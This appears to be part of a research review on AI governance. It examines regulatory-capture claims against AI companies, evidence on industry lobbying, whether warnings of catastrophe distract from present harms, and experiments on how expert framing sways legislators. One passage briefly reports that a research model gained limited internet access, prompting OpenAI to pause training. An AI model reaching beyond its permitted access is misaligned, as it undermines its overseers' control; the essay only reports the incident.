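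Persuasion and the different kinds of capture can produce the same rule, so outsiders can't tell from the rule alone which occurred. Suppose a regulator drops a plan for outside audits of AI models. If she did so because a company showed her that there were too few qualified auditors, she was persuaded. If she did so because she wanted a job at the company, this was capture of the traditional kind. Other kinds of capture are also possible. She may have been unable to check the company's enormous technical submission, or she may have trusted its engineers because she admired them.

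### Carpenter's standard of proof

A rule that suits an industry is therefore not enough to show that the industry captured it. Carpenter and Moss compare this inference to convicting a man of his father's murder because neighbours heard the two arguing. They ask anyone who alleges capture to show three things:

1. What the public interest is, in terms specific enough for someone else to prove wrong.
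2. That policy moved away from it and towards what the industry wanted.
3. That the industry intended this and did enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of the change.

Much of the older research on regulatory capture deduced a law's true purpose from its effects, as George Stigler, the economist who made the theory famous, thought researchers should. The flaw in this method, as the economist Roger Noll saw, is that every regulation redistributes income, so anyone who looks for winners will find some. Public and industry interests can also coincide, as Carpenter notes in *Detecting and Measuring Capture* (2013). For example, airlines and their passengers both want good air traffic control.

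Even evidence that a company intended to capture a regulator may not prove that it succeeded. In 1892 Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer, advised a railway president not to seek repeal of the law behind the federal railway commission. He predicted that the commission would increasingly take "the business and railroad view of things". The letter shows only what one interested lawyer expected, though scholars quoted it for decades as proof of capture. A leaked memo from an AI company about its plans for a regulator would have the same weakness.

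A banking case shows how hard the first step can be. While a customer was suing Citibank over late fees in the 1990s, the main regulator of national banks proposed to classify such fees as interest. That classification put Citibank under South Dakota's lenient law instead of California's, and the Supreme Court ruled for the bank. Although this looks like a favour to the industry, Kwak, who is very critical of the regulators, grants that one could plausibly expect credit to become cheaper if banks no longer had to follow fifty sets of state rules on fees.

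In an essay on ProMarket, Carpenter suggests measuring the public interest by the intent of the laws Congress has passed. An agency that keeps departing from its statute under industry pressure would then be a likely case of capture. But this benchmark doesn't work for SB 53, because the companies influenced the statute itself.

The rest of the standard is easier to apply to SB 53. The bill moved towards what its opponents wanted, and a legislative committee recorded that the changes answered their concerns. But nobody has shown that the version with audits would have served the public better. Illinois later required audits, so legislators there evidently thought them worthwhile, but their opinion doesn't prove that audits serve the public interest. If they were right, SB 53 may be a case of what Carpenter and Moss call weak capture, in which an industry reduces the benefit of a regulation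 but the public is still better off than with none. In strong capture, the public would be better off if the regulation were abolished or completely replaced. Weak capture is a reason to repair a law, although people often cite capture as a reason to have no law at all.

Carpenter and Moss admit that requiring proof of intent will cause researchers to miss some real cases, but they accept this because they think false accusations are currently more common. Researchers could miss many cases involving AI companies, since most evidence of what executives intend is in private messages. Cultural capture is even harder to prove. In *Cultural Capture in Black and White*, Kwak (2016) concedes that he can't isolate it, because every regulatory decision has more than enough causes to explain it. Researchers also haven't agreed on what to measure. According to The Regulatory Review's *The Elusiveness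 of Regulatory Capture*, there is no accepted answer to whether a single weakened rule or missed inspection would count.

### Evidence on how companies influence AI policy

Researchers have been better at describing how AI companies try to influence policy than at showing what those efforts achieve. For *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024) held 17 interviews about American policy in January and February 2024 with congressional staff, academics and people at think tanks and foundations. Four of the interviews were with experts from Britain or the European Union. The interviewer presented a table of ways to influence policy and asked which mattered most for AI. Agenda-setting came up in 15 interviews, advocacy such as private meetings and dinners in 13, influence over academics in 10 and control of information in 9.

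In the experts' examples of agenda-setting, companies tell officials that regulation would let China win an AI race, run workshops on which harms matter most, and publish voluntary policies, such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, that become the starting point for law. A former congressional staffer said that companies prefer to argue about technical details, and likened this to debating the military over its own statistics. The influence of status, part of Kwak's theory, came up in seven interviews. One expert thought that some politicians echo executives because they want to be close to "the cool tech CEO".

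Most of the experts did not think that companies had already captured American AI policy. A majority feared that capture would lead to weak rules or none. Only three discussed companies using regulation against competitors, which is what Sacks alleges. One of those three thought legal barriers mattered little when a training run costs a billion dollars.

These interviews are good evidence of what well-placed people had noticed by early 2024, before any American state had passed a law like SB 53. They can't show how often companies use each method or whether it works. Wei and colleagues did not choose the experts at random and approached nobody then employed by a developer of general-purpose AI. The table may also have prompted the experts to mention methods they would not otherwise have thought of. The experts named 14 different goals when asked what AI regulation should achieve for the public,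 so they would have struggled to agree even on Carpenter's first step.

The number 15 is also easy to misread, because Wei and colleagues class agenda-setting as a kind of information capture, while Wagner used that term for a flood of complex material. Wei and colleagues call such a flood "information overload", and only one expert mentioned it.

Birhane and colleagues drew up a wider list of 27 mechanisms and searched for them in 100 news articles, 25 from a collection that researchers had shared in a private forum and 75 from Reuters coverage around three international AI summits. They counted 249 instances and found none in 11 of the articles. The most common argument against regulation, that it stifles innovation, appeared in 16 articles.

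Two people read each article. Before they discussed their answers, they had picked exactly the same mechanisms for 21 articles, some of the same ones for 44, and none of the same ones for the other 35. They then resolved their differences by discussion and dropped any label they could not agree on. This is a reasonable way to improve a catalogue, but a different pair of readers might have reached a very different total. The choice of articles also mattered, since lobbying appeared in 40% of the articles from the forum and only 3% of those from Reuters.

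Most of the 249 instances would not meet Carpenter's standard. The mechanisms include exaggerating what a technology can do, playing down its risks and complaining that rules are unfair, all of which a company can do without changing any regulation. Birhane and colleagues don't claim to measure how much capture occurs, yet they urge policymakers to treat it as an emergency. Investigators can use the catalogue to decide what to look for, but it can't by itself show that capture is an emergency.

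### Who gives regulators evidence

Information capture should leave traces in the written comments that people send to agencies. Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, examined comments on 40 federal dockets, which are the public files for proposed rules and requests for information about AI. They left out anything under two pages, mass mailings and supplementary attachments, which reduced 13,698 comments to 2,664. They then used a language model to extract the sources that each comment cited. If companies were overwhelming regulators with technical evidence, one might expect businesses to cite the most. They cited less than any other kind of organisation:

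| Type of commenter | Citations compared with a business comment of the same length |
|---|---|
| University | 2.4 times as many |
| Civil society group | 2.3 times |
| Government body | 2.2 times |
| Trade association or coalition | 1.7 times |
| Individual | 0.6 times |

A comment of typical length would contain about four citations if it came from a business and about nine if it came from a civil society group. Universities cited research articles about eight times as often as businesses did. Tran and colleagues point out that businesses' sparse citation is at odds with the industry's calls for evidence-based policy.

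They also expected businesses to cite their own work more than other commenters did, as food companies had in an earlier public health study. Instead, 38 organisations of several kinds, about 5% of all commenters, made 54.8% of the self-citations. Thirteen were civil society groups, ten were businesses, nine were universities and six were trade associations or coalitions.

Tran and colleagues find little support for the idea that comments alone give industry control through information. That is a fair reading of the citations, but citations are an imperfect test of Wagner's theory. Wagner was concerned with volume, and comparing comments of equal length can't reveal whether a company writes more. Tran and colleagues also removed attachments, which could have added to the volume. Besides, a company's most persuasive information often comes from its own systems, so there may be no published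 source to cite.

About one in five of the citations the model extracted did not match those found by human readers. Tran and colleagues also did not study why commenters cited a source, and they could not tell whether any of the citations influenced a regulator.

### The calls to slow down

Sacks's accusation, by contrast, is about companies that ask to be regulated more. In 2026 such requests became much more ambitious. On 28 July more than 1,100 employees of AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. They asked the US government to back an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development, in which AI systems do much of the work of building their successors. In September Amodei called for a slowdown, and Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk backed him.

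In a November essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei described the law he wanted. The law would require risk assessments and outside testing, place evaluators inside the labs and let the government block risky training. A company would also have to wait, perhaps for 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposed a general pause. Axios reported in December that Sacks called the plan "regulatory capture", the same charge he had made during his 2025 dispute with Clark.

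Anthropic faced the opposite criticism that month, when the statement organised by the Center for AI Safety objected that the company warns against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The organisers also cited the company's February decision to drop its unilateral commitments to pause.

By Carpenter's standard, it is too early to call Amodei's plan capture. It was still a proposal in early December and had not changed policy, so Sacks has identified an attempt at most. He would also need to say what the public interest is, which he and Amodei disagree about. Calling the plan capture assumes that the public mainly needs fast growth and many competitors, in which case a compulsory wait harms it. If the public mainly needs protection from a system that nobody can control, the wait may help.

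People who accuse others of regulatory capture can have interests of their own. *Regulatory Capture's Self‐Serving Application* calls for more research into how people use the idea in practice, and Wei and colleagues question the sincerity of some companies that make the accusation. The same standard applies to a decision not to regulate. If the White House rejected Amodei's plan and AI investors were delighted, that would not prove that investors had captured the White House.

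### What each motive predicts

Economists call the strategy that Sacks describes "raising rivals' costs." Suppose a safety law costs every AI developer $40 million a year. A company with $20 billion in revenue would spend 0.2% of it on compliance, but a startup with $100 million would spend 40% and might close. The large company would gain from the law if the startup's former customers then brought it more than $40 million a year in extra profit.

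SB 53's exemption for companies with less than $500 million in revenue would remove that gain, and Anthropic's part in proposing it is evidence that the company did not want to crush startups. The exemption does not protect a rival with $2 billion in revenue, which would spend 2%, ten times the large company's share. It also doesn't quite fit a pure concern for safety, because a small company can build a dangerous model. It looks more like a compromise to get the law passed.

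The other possible motives are sincere concern about the danger, or both concern and self-interest. Each predicts different behaviour:

| Situation | Raising rivals' costs | Sincere concern | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| A useful safety rule would cost the company more than its rivals | Opposes it | Supports it | Supports the aim but tries to shift the cost |
| The company lobbies in private | Asks for lighter duties than it calls for in public | Asks for the same duties | Defends the main rule but bargains over its own duties |
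| Rivals slow down and let outsiders verify it | Speeds up to gain ground | Slows down too | Slows down if its position is safe |
| Good evidence shows that the danger is smaller | Still wants the rule | Asks for less | Gives up the rule slowly |

Sacks's own test, whether Anthropic and OpenAI would slow down without waiting for the government, is not in the table because it separates the motives poorly. A company that wants to burden its rivals won't slow down alone, but a company that sincerely fears a race might not either if it expects a less careful rival to take the lead. The complaint that Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause has the same problem, because that decision fits both motives even though it may well have made the company less safe.

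A company that slows down alone provides better evidence of sincerity, because it gives something up by delaying. Anthropic's six-week postponement of its next training run is weak evidence of this kind. OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, but only after a research model had gained limited internet access. A company might stop for that reason just to protect itself from a costly accident.

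The 2024 fight over SB 1047 is more informative. OpenAI, Google and Meta all objected to the strict bill, which they should have welcomed if large developers generally saw safety laws as a way to hold back smaller rivals. This counts strongly against Sacks's theory as a general account of the industry at the time, though it doesn't establish what any single company wanted. Anthropic had the bill softened before cautiously supporting it, as the table predicts for a company with both motives.

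Amodei's November plan is also a mixed case. Anthropic already publishes risk assessments and has given outside evaluators access to its offices, so rules requiring these things would be easier for it to meet than for rivals that have yet to start. Two years earlier, the former congressional staffer in the study by Wei and colleagues described this strategy, in which a large company turns its existing practices into law so that its competitors have to match them. But a company that believed in its own precautions would also want others to adopt them.

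Large firms' acceptance of a rule that hinders newcomers is weak evidence of regulatory capture. In 1992, for example, the economist Kip Viscusi noticed that large firms had stopped asking for changes to American limits on cotton dust once they had paid to comply, and he concluded that they liked the barrier to newcomers. Carpenter and Moss reply that the rule might have lasted because the public supported it, or because American regulations are hard to change.

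The rest of the plan would restrict Anthropic more directly. A government that can block risky training could block Anthropic's, and a compulsory wait would most disadvantage a company with a strong new model ready to use. But the wait would also stop a close competitor from using a better model to overtake that company. Whether Anthropic would gain overall depends on how far ahead it is, which outsiders can't judge well.

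The employees' letter is harder to explain as an attempt to raise rivals' costs. Its signatories don't run the companies, and their request would restrict their own employers. Many of them probably own shares that would lose value if AI progress slowed. But signing a letter alongside a thousand colleagues carries little risk, and an international agreement could help American companies by holding back Chinese ones. The letter is fairly good evidence that many people in the industry are worried, but much weaker evidence of what executives want from a law.

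Records of private lobbying could reveal more about a company's motives. Wei and colleagues observed that many companies that support AI regulation in public are much less supportive in private. If Anthropic's lobbyists were asking Congress to soften the duties that Amodei calls for in his essays, Sacks would have a much stronger case for regulatory capture. His case would be weaker if they were asking for the same duties, or for stricter ones that fell mainly on Anthropic. However, voters rarely learn what companies ask for in private meetings.

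## Whether warnings of catastrophe draw attention from present harms

Sacks thinks that Anthropic warns of catastrophe to get rules that burden its rivals. Other critics think such warnings help the whole industry, by drawing attention away from the harm its products already do. Their case, the distraction argument, has three premises:

1. The public, journalists and lawmakers can attend to only a few problems at a time.
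2. Warnings of an AI catastrophe take some of that attention from present harms, such as discrimination, misinformation and lost privacy.
3. AI companies gain from the shift, because rules about a future catastrophe interfere less with what they sell today.

The best-known version of this argument is a June 2023 editorial in *Nature*, part of which the AI Now Institute reprinted. The editorial argued that the idea of an all-powerful machine makes countries compete to develop AI, which attracts investment and weakens the case for regulation, and that talk of doom lets a narrow group of executives and technologists dominate the debate. Amba Kak, AI Now's director, told the journal that letters from industry leaders were "essentially drawing boundaries around who counts as an expert in this conversation". In *Scientific American*, Alex Hanna and Emily Bender wrote that the real dangers were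 existing ones, such as wrongful arrests, deepfake pornography and software that helps employers underpay workers.

The third premise is doubtful, because companies also argue that warnings of catastrophe distract from present harms. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) notes that Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, said current problems deserved full attention and doubted the more futuristic predictions. OpenAI likewise suggested in 2024 that California regulate hiring bias instead of weapons risks. A company can gain from attention to either kind of harm, depending on which rules would cost it more. Warnings of catastrophe could still draw attention from present harms even if no company gained from it.

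### Three experiments with headlines

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), two political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested the second premise on individuals in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. They registered their hypotheses in advance and ran three online experiments, for which they recruited 10,800 participants: 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and another 4,800 Americans in June.

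In each experiment, one group read five headlines, with short introductions, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. A second group read about immediate dangers and a third about AI's benefits, while a control group read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times, so that the groups would differ only in what they read about.

Participants then rated existential risks, immediate risks and benefits. Depending on the experiment, they judged whether AI was capable of causing each outcome, how likely it was within ten years, and how significant its impact would be. The table shows how the existential headlines changed these ratings. The p-values show how easily chance alone could produce such a change, and are adjusted for the number of hypotheses tested.

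| Rating | Experiment | Scale | Change in points | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | First | 1 to 5 | +0.28 | Below 0.01 |
| | Third | 1 to 5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | Third | 1 to 10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | First | 1 to 5 | +0.18 | Below 0.01 |
| | Third | 1 to 5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | Third | 1 to 10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
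| Likelihood of immediate harm | Second | 1 to 10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | Third | 1 to 10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate harm | Second | 1 to 10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | Third | 1 to 10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

Headlines about existential risk made participants more inclined to think that AI could cause a catastrophe, but did not consistently lower their concern about immediate harms. In the third experiment, participants rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones, even after reading these headlines.

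One result favours the distraction argument. In the second experiment, people who had read the existential headlines rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower, a difference that narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance after the adjustment. In the third and largest experiment, the rating rose slightly. The unadjusted p-value of 0.45 implies a margin of error of about 0.3 points either way, so the true effect could still be a fall of up to about 0.2 points, but a fall of 0.42 is unlikely.

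The experiments are good evidence that a few alarming headlines don't make people care much less about present harms. They are weaker evidence on whether risks compete for limited attention, because participants could rate every risk a ten. The first two experiments also included rankings and a petition for responsible AI, which come closer to a forced choice, but Hoes and Gilardi based their test of distraction on the ratings. By 2024, the control group had also lived through a year of extinction warnings, so the experiments measured only the effect of a few more.

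### Which warnings move people to act

*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) tested which messages about AI would make people most likely to act, for example by signing a petition or contacting a representative. In October 2025, 1,063 Americans compared 18 messages, three on each of six themes. In each of 15 rounds, they saw four messages and picked the most and least compelling. Jobs scored highest on average, followed by children. Weapons of mass destruction came in the middle, and existential risk came last, behind inequality and mental health. Existential risk did best among people aged 18 to 24, who ranked it fourth.

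The method gives only relative scores, so even the lowest-ranked messages might persuade many people. Three messages are too few to represent a theme well. For example, one line about an AI therapist that made someone doubt what was real substantially lowered the average for mental health. The test also did not record whether anyone went on to sign or write anything.

Trippenbach and Scala work for the Seismic Foundation, which The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) describes as a group of marketing veterans now focused on AI safety. Their paper openly aims to build public pressure for AI regulation. They hope that laws prompted by worries about jobs and children will also reduce the risk of catastrophe. Their finding that extinction makes a poor campaign message is somewhat more credible because they take the risk of extinction seriously themselves, but it also supports the kind of campaign that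 a group of marketers would want to run.

If existential risk is the theme least likely to move people, it seems unlikely to draw public attention from the others. Trippenbach and colleagues also found that Google searches for "AI extinction" stayed low after the extinction statement of May 2023 and the Bletchley Park summit that November. Searches for "AI suicide" rose much more sharply in August 2025, after news reports about the death of a California teenager, and searches for "AI regulation" rose with them.

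Press coverage of both kinds of danger grew after OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022. In Sweden, articles about short-term risks increased more than articles about long-term ones, according to *Setting the AI Agenda* (2024). *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (2024) compared 200 sentences about danger from before the release with 200 from after it. The share that presented AI as the source of the danger rose from about a third to about two-thirds. Much of the increase came from sentences about specific abuses such as fraud, but mentions of very broad or unspecified threats also roughly doubled.

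None of this evidence shows how institutions divide their attention. A reader can worry about two things at once, but a two-day summit has a fixed number of sessions, and a minister may listen to a few advisers more than to public opinion. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) accepts Hoes and Gilardi's result as evidence against distraction in individuals, but says it leaves open the effect on institutional agendas, funding and regulation.

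### The Bletchley agenda

The best institutional evidence for the distraction argument is the agenda of the first international AI safety summit, which Britain held at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. The UK government's introduction to the event, *AI Safety Summit* (2023), named misuse of AI and loss of control over it as the two main concerns. The government said that it did not mean to minimise misinformation, bias or mass automation, but that existing international bodies and national governments were better placed to deal with them.

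The UK government's *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023), a set of summaries that the government discussed with the session chairs, describes four first-day discussions about risks. Three covered misuse, unpredictable leaps in capability and loss of control, respectively. The fourth covered risks ranging from election disruption to global inequality. The loss-of-control group concluded that current models posed no existential risk, but that there was too little evidence to rule it out for future ones. The fourth group used "existential" differently, calling AI's known risks "an existential threat to democracy, human rights, civil rights, fairness, and equality".

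More than 100 civil society organisations had already written to the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, to complain about the summit. Their letter, quoted by UNI Global Union, called it a closed-door event "overly focused on speculation" about systems built by the companies that wanted to shape the rules. Kak said in AI Now Institute's *U.K.’s AI Safety Summit Ends With Limited but Meaningful Progress* that there had been "a complete industry capture of this conversation". Kak did take part on both days, so critics were not entirely excluded. In *Remarks from AI Now ED Amba Kak on Day 2*, she warned government leaders and company executives about the growing dominance of a handful of firms.

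Companies may have influenced the agenda through their vocabulary. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Safety Summit Faces Criticisms for Narrow Focus* reports that four companies launched an industry body in July 2023 and defined "frontier" models as those that exceed the most advanced existing ones. Andrew Strait of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, objected that this moving target left out every model already in use. That September, the British government renamed its Foundation Model Taskforce the Frontier AI Taskforce. It adopted the companies' term but not the exclusion of all existing models that Strait objected to most, because its own definition covered models that "match or exceed" the most advanced ones.

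The agenda of the UK's 2023 AI Safety Summit clearly tilted towards catastrophe, which took up three of the four sessions. This drew attention from present harms only if the government would otherwise have spent that effort on them, and without the warnings of 2023 it might not have held a summit at all. Other bodies were working on present harms, as the government said. The Council of Europe, for example, was negotiating a treaty on AI and human rights. The UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023) reports participants as saying that addressing frontier risks was "not mutually exclusive" with addressing existing harms. That is true in principle, but the government, as host, also had reason to report it after criticism of the agenda.

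The two-day summit also had a lasting effect, because Britain used it to launch an AI Safety Institute. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* says the institute's mission is to minimise surprise from "rapid and unexpected advances in AI". The chair's summary promised that the institute would also study social harms such as bias, but that mission gives it good reason to put future dangers first.

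### Laws and budgets

US policymakers kept working on present harms after the 2023 warnings of catastrophe. Between June and November that year, members of Congress introduced bills on workers' rights, deepfakes and election interference. President Biden's executive order, issued two days before the Bletchley summit, dealt with bias, fraud and lost jobs as well as dangerous models. In California, Governor Newsom signed more than a dozen bills on known harms in the month before he vetoed SB 1047.

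Swoboda and colleagues cite the executive order and Newsom's decisions to argue that fears of distraction are largely unsupported. One of them, Risto Uuk, works at the Future of Life Institute, which organised the March 2023 call for a pause, so he has a stake in the answer. The examples show that lawmakers still addressed present harms, but not what they would have done if nobody had warned of extinction, because ChatGPT drew attention to every kind of AI risk at about the same time.

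Even a full count of bills or hearings by subject would not show how much attention present harms would have received without the warnings. Suppose a legislature held 20 hearings on AI in 2022, all on present harms, and 60 in 2024, of which 40 were on present harms and 20 on catastrophe. Hearings on present harms doubled. But if the legislature would otherwise have held 60 hearings on present harms in 2024, the warnings displaced 20 of them. If it would otherwise have held only 30, the warnings added ten. A better test would compare similar legislatures that heard the warnings at different times.

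The same question applies to money, which is easier to count. At the Bletchley summit, Britain and its partners announced £80 million for AI projects in Africa, and on the summit's first day ten American foundations promised more than $200 million for work that mostly concerned present harms. The Philadelphia Inquirer reports that wealthy technology donors spent hundreds of millions of dollars over a decade persuading elite institutions to take existential risk seriously.

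Private donations of this kind don't necessarily take money from other causes, because a donor who fears extinction might never have paid for a study of hiring software. But public money spent on one institute is not available for another. The donors also paid to train people who went on to work in AI companies, think tanks and the US government. A few officials who decide which briefings reach a minister could change a government's agenda considerably, and a survey of newspaper readers would not detect their influence.

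### Whether the two concerns support each other

Some researchers think attention to one kind of harm helps with the other. In *AI Poses Doomsday Risks*, an August 2023 article for TIME, Brauner and Chan argued that addressing AI's current problems could help prevent extinction. For example, an outside auditor with access to a model before release can check both whether it is biased and whether it will help with weapons. Trippenbach and colleagues make a similar case for liability rules and whistleblower protection, which legislators might adopt after a chatbot harms a child, though they admit that legislators might stop at something shallow, such as age limits. Richards and colleagues, who consider extinction by a rogue AI very unlikely, also think that work on present concerns would reduce longer-term dangers.

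Arvind Narayanan, who had earlier doubted forecasts of extinction, changed his mind about whether such warnings distract from present harms. When Hoes and Gilardi's paper came out, he wrote that he had been wrong about this and had thought so for over a year. He added that the safety and ethics groups had often benefited from each other in policy since Biden's order, though they were generally unwilling to work together. His view deserves some weight because he had accepted the distraction argument and still rejects much of what the safety side believes.

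The two concerns can still conflict in the details. Swoboda and colleagues cite the removal of prejudice and abuse from training data, which may be a priority for present harms but do little to keep an advanced system under control. Whether a remedy helps with both also depends on how legislators write the law. A general duty to report incidents would help with both kinds of harm, but the duties in SB 53 mostly concern catastrophic risk.

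Even if warnings of catastrophe take some attention from present harms, that is a mistake only if catastrophe deserves less attention than it gets. *Nature and the machines* criticises the *Nature* editorial for ignoring the consequences of being wrong, which would be enormous if the danger proved real. *Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025) replies in effect that nobody has observed the abilities such a disaster would require, so governments should put demonstrated harms first. It appeared before the agent incidents of 2026, which weaken its case somewhat.

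## What expert framing does to policymakers' decisions

Hoes and Gilardi tested headlines on members of the public rather than policymakers. An expert's framing of AI risk can change a law only if a legislator or official notices it, believes something different because of it, takes a different position, and gets that position into the final text. A senator may read a briefing about AI and biological weapons without believing it, or believe it and still vote with her party. Researchers have run experiments on policymakers' attention, beliefs and positions, but among the main experiments, only the one on attention was about AI.

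### Attention

In late 2021, a year before ChatGPT came out, two political scientists worked with a non-partisan AI think tank to email all of the roughly 7,300 US state legislators (Schiff and Schiff 2023, *Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-Setting*). Each office received one of six versions at random. The email contained expert information with a fact sheet, a story, or, as a control, only background on the think tank. It also presented AI as a matter of either economic and international competition or ethics. One of the stories was about Robert Williams, whom police wrongly arrested because of facial recognition software.

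Offices that received expert information engaged 28% more than the control group, and those that received a story engaged 34% more. Schiff and Schiff consider the two equally effective. Offices engaged as much with the ethical frame as with the economic one, and Schiff and Schiff add in a later summary that this was true regardless of party.

"Engagement" means someone clicked a link, or signed up for or attended a webinar that December. In many offices that person was probably an aide. The percentages are relative to the control group, so they don't show how many offices engaged. An increase of 28% could mean 64 offices in every thousand instead of 50, or 640 instead of 500.

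The control email was also a weak comparison, because it offered little besides an introduction to an organisation and a link to its website. Legislators considering an AI bill usually hear from several sides at once, and the experiment did not test which message has the most influence in that situation.

Schiff and Schiff compared emails that framed AI in different ways and found no sign that legislators responded only to those about competition with China. If they had, people who warn about discrimination would have had trouble getting a hearing, and companies that prefer to talk about growth would have started with an advantage. But Schiff and Schiff did not send an email about human extinction, or one that dismissed such fears as speculative, so their results can't show how legislators respond to the framings that companies and safety researchers now argue about.

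Well-staffed legislatures engaged more, so the legislatures with the least access to information were also the hardest to reach. Offices in states that had not yet legislated on AI also engaged more, so an email to legislators in California, New York or Illinois might attract less interest now than it did in 2021.

A single email is a small intervention, and framing usually works through months of public discussion. In *Framing contestation and public influence on policymakers*, Schiff (2024) looked for this kind of influence on Congress. He collected about 4.9 million public tweets with the hashtag #AI, 1,477 tweets about AI by members of Congress, and 5,773 *New York Times* articles, all from 2017 to 2019. He used keywords to find three frames: innovation, ethics, and competition with other countries. He tested whether members of Congress tweeted more about AI in weeks when the public did.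 The table shows how many more tweets members of Congress posted when the number of public tweets rose by one standard deviation (a typical fluctuation).

| Frame | Congress's average tweets per week | Extra tweets | Increase | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All AI tweets | 6.66 | 1.49 | 22.4% | 0.003 |
| Innovation | 2.28 | 0.46 | 20.2% | 0.015 |
| Ethics | 1.98 | 0.26 | 13.1% | 0.149 |
| Competition | 0.81 | 0.03 | 3.7% | 0.733 |

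In the other direction, a similar rise in Congress's tweets was associated with only a 2.4% rise in the public's tweets. Schiff concludes that the public leads Congress's attention to AI but has no special role in drawing attention to ethics.

The evidence is better for the general pattern than for a difference between frames. The estimates for innovation and ethics are close enough that chance could explain the gap, and Congress posted only about two tweets a week on ethics. Schiff warns against reading the results as cause and effect, since a news event could have prompted both groups. People who tweet with #AI are also an unusual sample of the public.

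Over those three years, the share of Congress's AI tweets that discussed ethics rose from almost zero to about half, while the public's share rose only from 5% or 6% to 8%. Public tweets therefore can't account for most of Congress's new interest in ethics. Experts, advocates or companies may have been responsible, but Schiff did not track them as separate groups.

Schiff found in *Looking through a policy window with tinted glasses* that broad statements about ethics in American AI policy often did not lead to specific measures. He suggests that such measures may be technically difficult, conflict with some people's values, or not fit what a particular agency can do.

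### Beliefs and positions

In *Do Policy Makers Listen to Experts?*, Lee (2021) found that American local and state policymakers moved their beliefs and policy preferences towards expert evidence whether or not it favoured their side. In a national survey, he showed them established expert findings on three policy debates, chosen so that some would be more welcome to Republicans and others to Democrats.

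*The Democratic Dilemma among Elites* similarly reports that legislators' beliefs about the cost of policy proposals were inaccurate and biased, but became more accurate after they saw expert research. Their beliefs also came to match their positions on the proposals more closely.

Cosponsoring a bill is a public act, whereas a politician can easily give a researcher the reasonable answer in a survey. In *How Responsive Are Legislators to Policy Information?*, Zelizer (2018) tested whether giving state legislators research on real bills changed their support. As he describes in the Niskanen Center's *Policymakers Follow Informed Expertise* (2022), he became an unpaid intern in 2015 for a group of legislators in a southern state who were interested in veterans' affairs. He prepared briefings on 16 bills, picked four at random for each of about 75 legislators, and gave each of them a short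 written report and about 15 minutes of discussion. He estimates that talking to 20 legislators persuaded one to cosponsor a bill.

Zelizer repeated the experiment in 2016 and also looked at legislators who shared an office with someone he had briefed. The effect on these office mates was about 60% as large as the effect on those he briefed, so it would take about 33 meetings to win one cosponsor among them.

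One of his briefings covered a scholarship that paid for a limited number of course credits. Students training to be military officers had to take extra classes, so they reached the limit before they graduated. The bill would have exempted those classes from the limit. Most legislators like that kind of proposal, but it failed because it cost money. Even a briefing that wins a cosponsor may therefore have no effect on the law.

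Christian Fong studied what happens when a member of Congress joins a committee in the middle of a term and begins to learn its subject. Colleagues who regularly cosponsored that member's bills then voted with the member about four more times per session. That is a small share of hundreds of votes, but these colleagues already agreed 73% of the time, so there was little disagreement left to remove. If legislators follow each other on AI in the same way, a company or a safety group could gain more by convincing one trusted specialist than by emailing every office.

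The clearest evidence that research can change a policy comes from experiments with 2,150 Brazilian municipalities, reported in *How Research Affects Policy* (Hjort, Moreira and colleagues, 2021). In one experiment, mayors were willing to pay to learn the results of policy evaluations, and changed their beliefs when they did. They gave more weight to larger studies, but did not care whether a study came from a rich or a poor country. In another, the researchers told mayors about evidence that reminder letters to taxpayers work, which made their municipalities 10 percentage points more likely to send such letters.

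These experiments are good evidence that politicians do listen. But none of them concerns AI, which differs in ways that probably matter. A reminder letter is a simple measure that researchers had already shown to work, and few people have a reason to lobby against it. Lee's findings were also well established. Experts disagree about what the evidence on catastrophic AI risk shows, so even an official eager to follow the evidence has to decide which experts to believe.

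The messenger and the subject probably matter too. Legislators had more reason to trust Zelizer, who worked for their colleagues, than to trust a company's lobbyist. Veterans' bills also divide the parties less than most bills do. Frontier AI was prominent and contested by 2026, and Zelizer expects legislators to copy each other much less on bills that are either, because they would already be better informed.

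### The final text

When American agencies explain a final rule, they often cite comments on the draft. *Hearing, Not Heeding* (2026), by Alexander Love, examined 854 federal rules issued between 2017 and 2023. According to Tran and colleagues, Love found that roughly two-thirds of agencies' citations to comments came with no change to the binding text. Agencies often cited comments they went on to reject, especially those from well-resourced groups. Love argues that acknowledging a comment helps an agency defend its rule in court while still doing what it prefers.

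The other third of the citations may not all reflect influence, since an agency may have planned some of those changes already. A group can also have influence without changing the text, as when a consumer group persuades a wavering agency to keep a requirement.

Other researchers have found agencies more responsive, at least to small requests. *When Will They Listen?* examined rules with large economic effects and found that agencies made changes on 42% of the issues that commenters raised. Commenters who asked only for clearer wording got a change more than half the time, but those who asked for substantive changes succeeded significantly less often.

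Tran and colleagues cite older work by Susan Webb Yackee and others, who found that well-resourced commenters, particularly businesses, had disproportionate influence on final rules. In a survey of 115 former regulators at the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), respondents said they valued comments that contained data and technical recommendations. Companies are often well placed to supply both.

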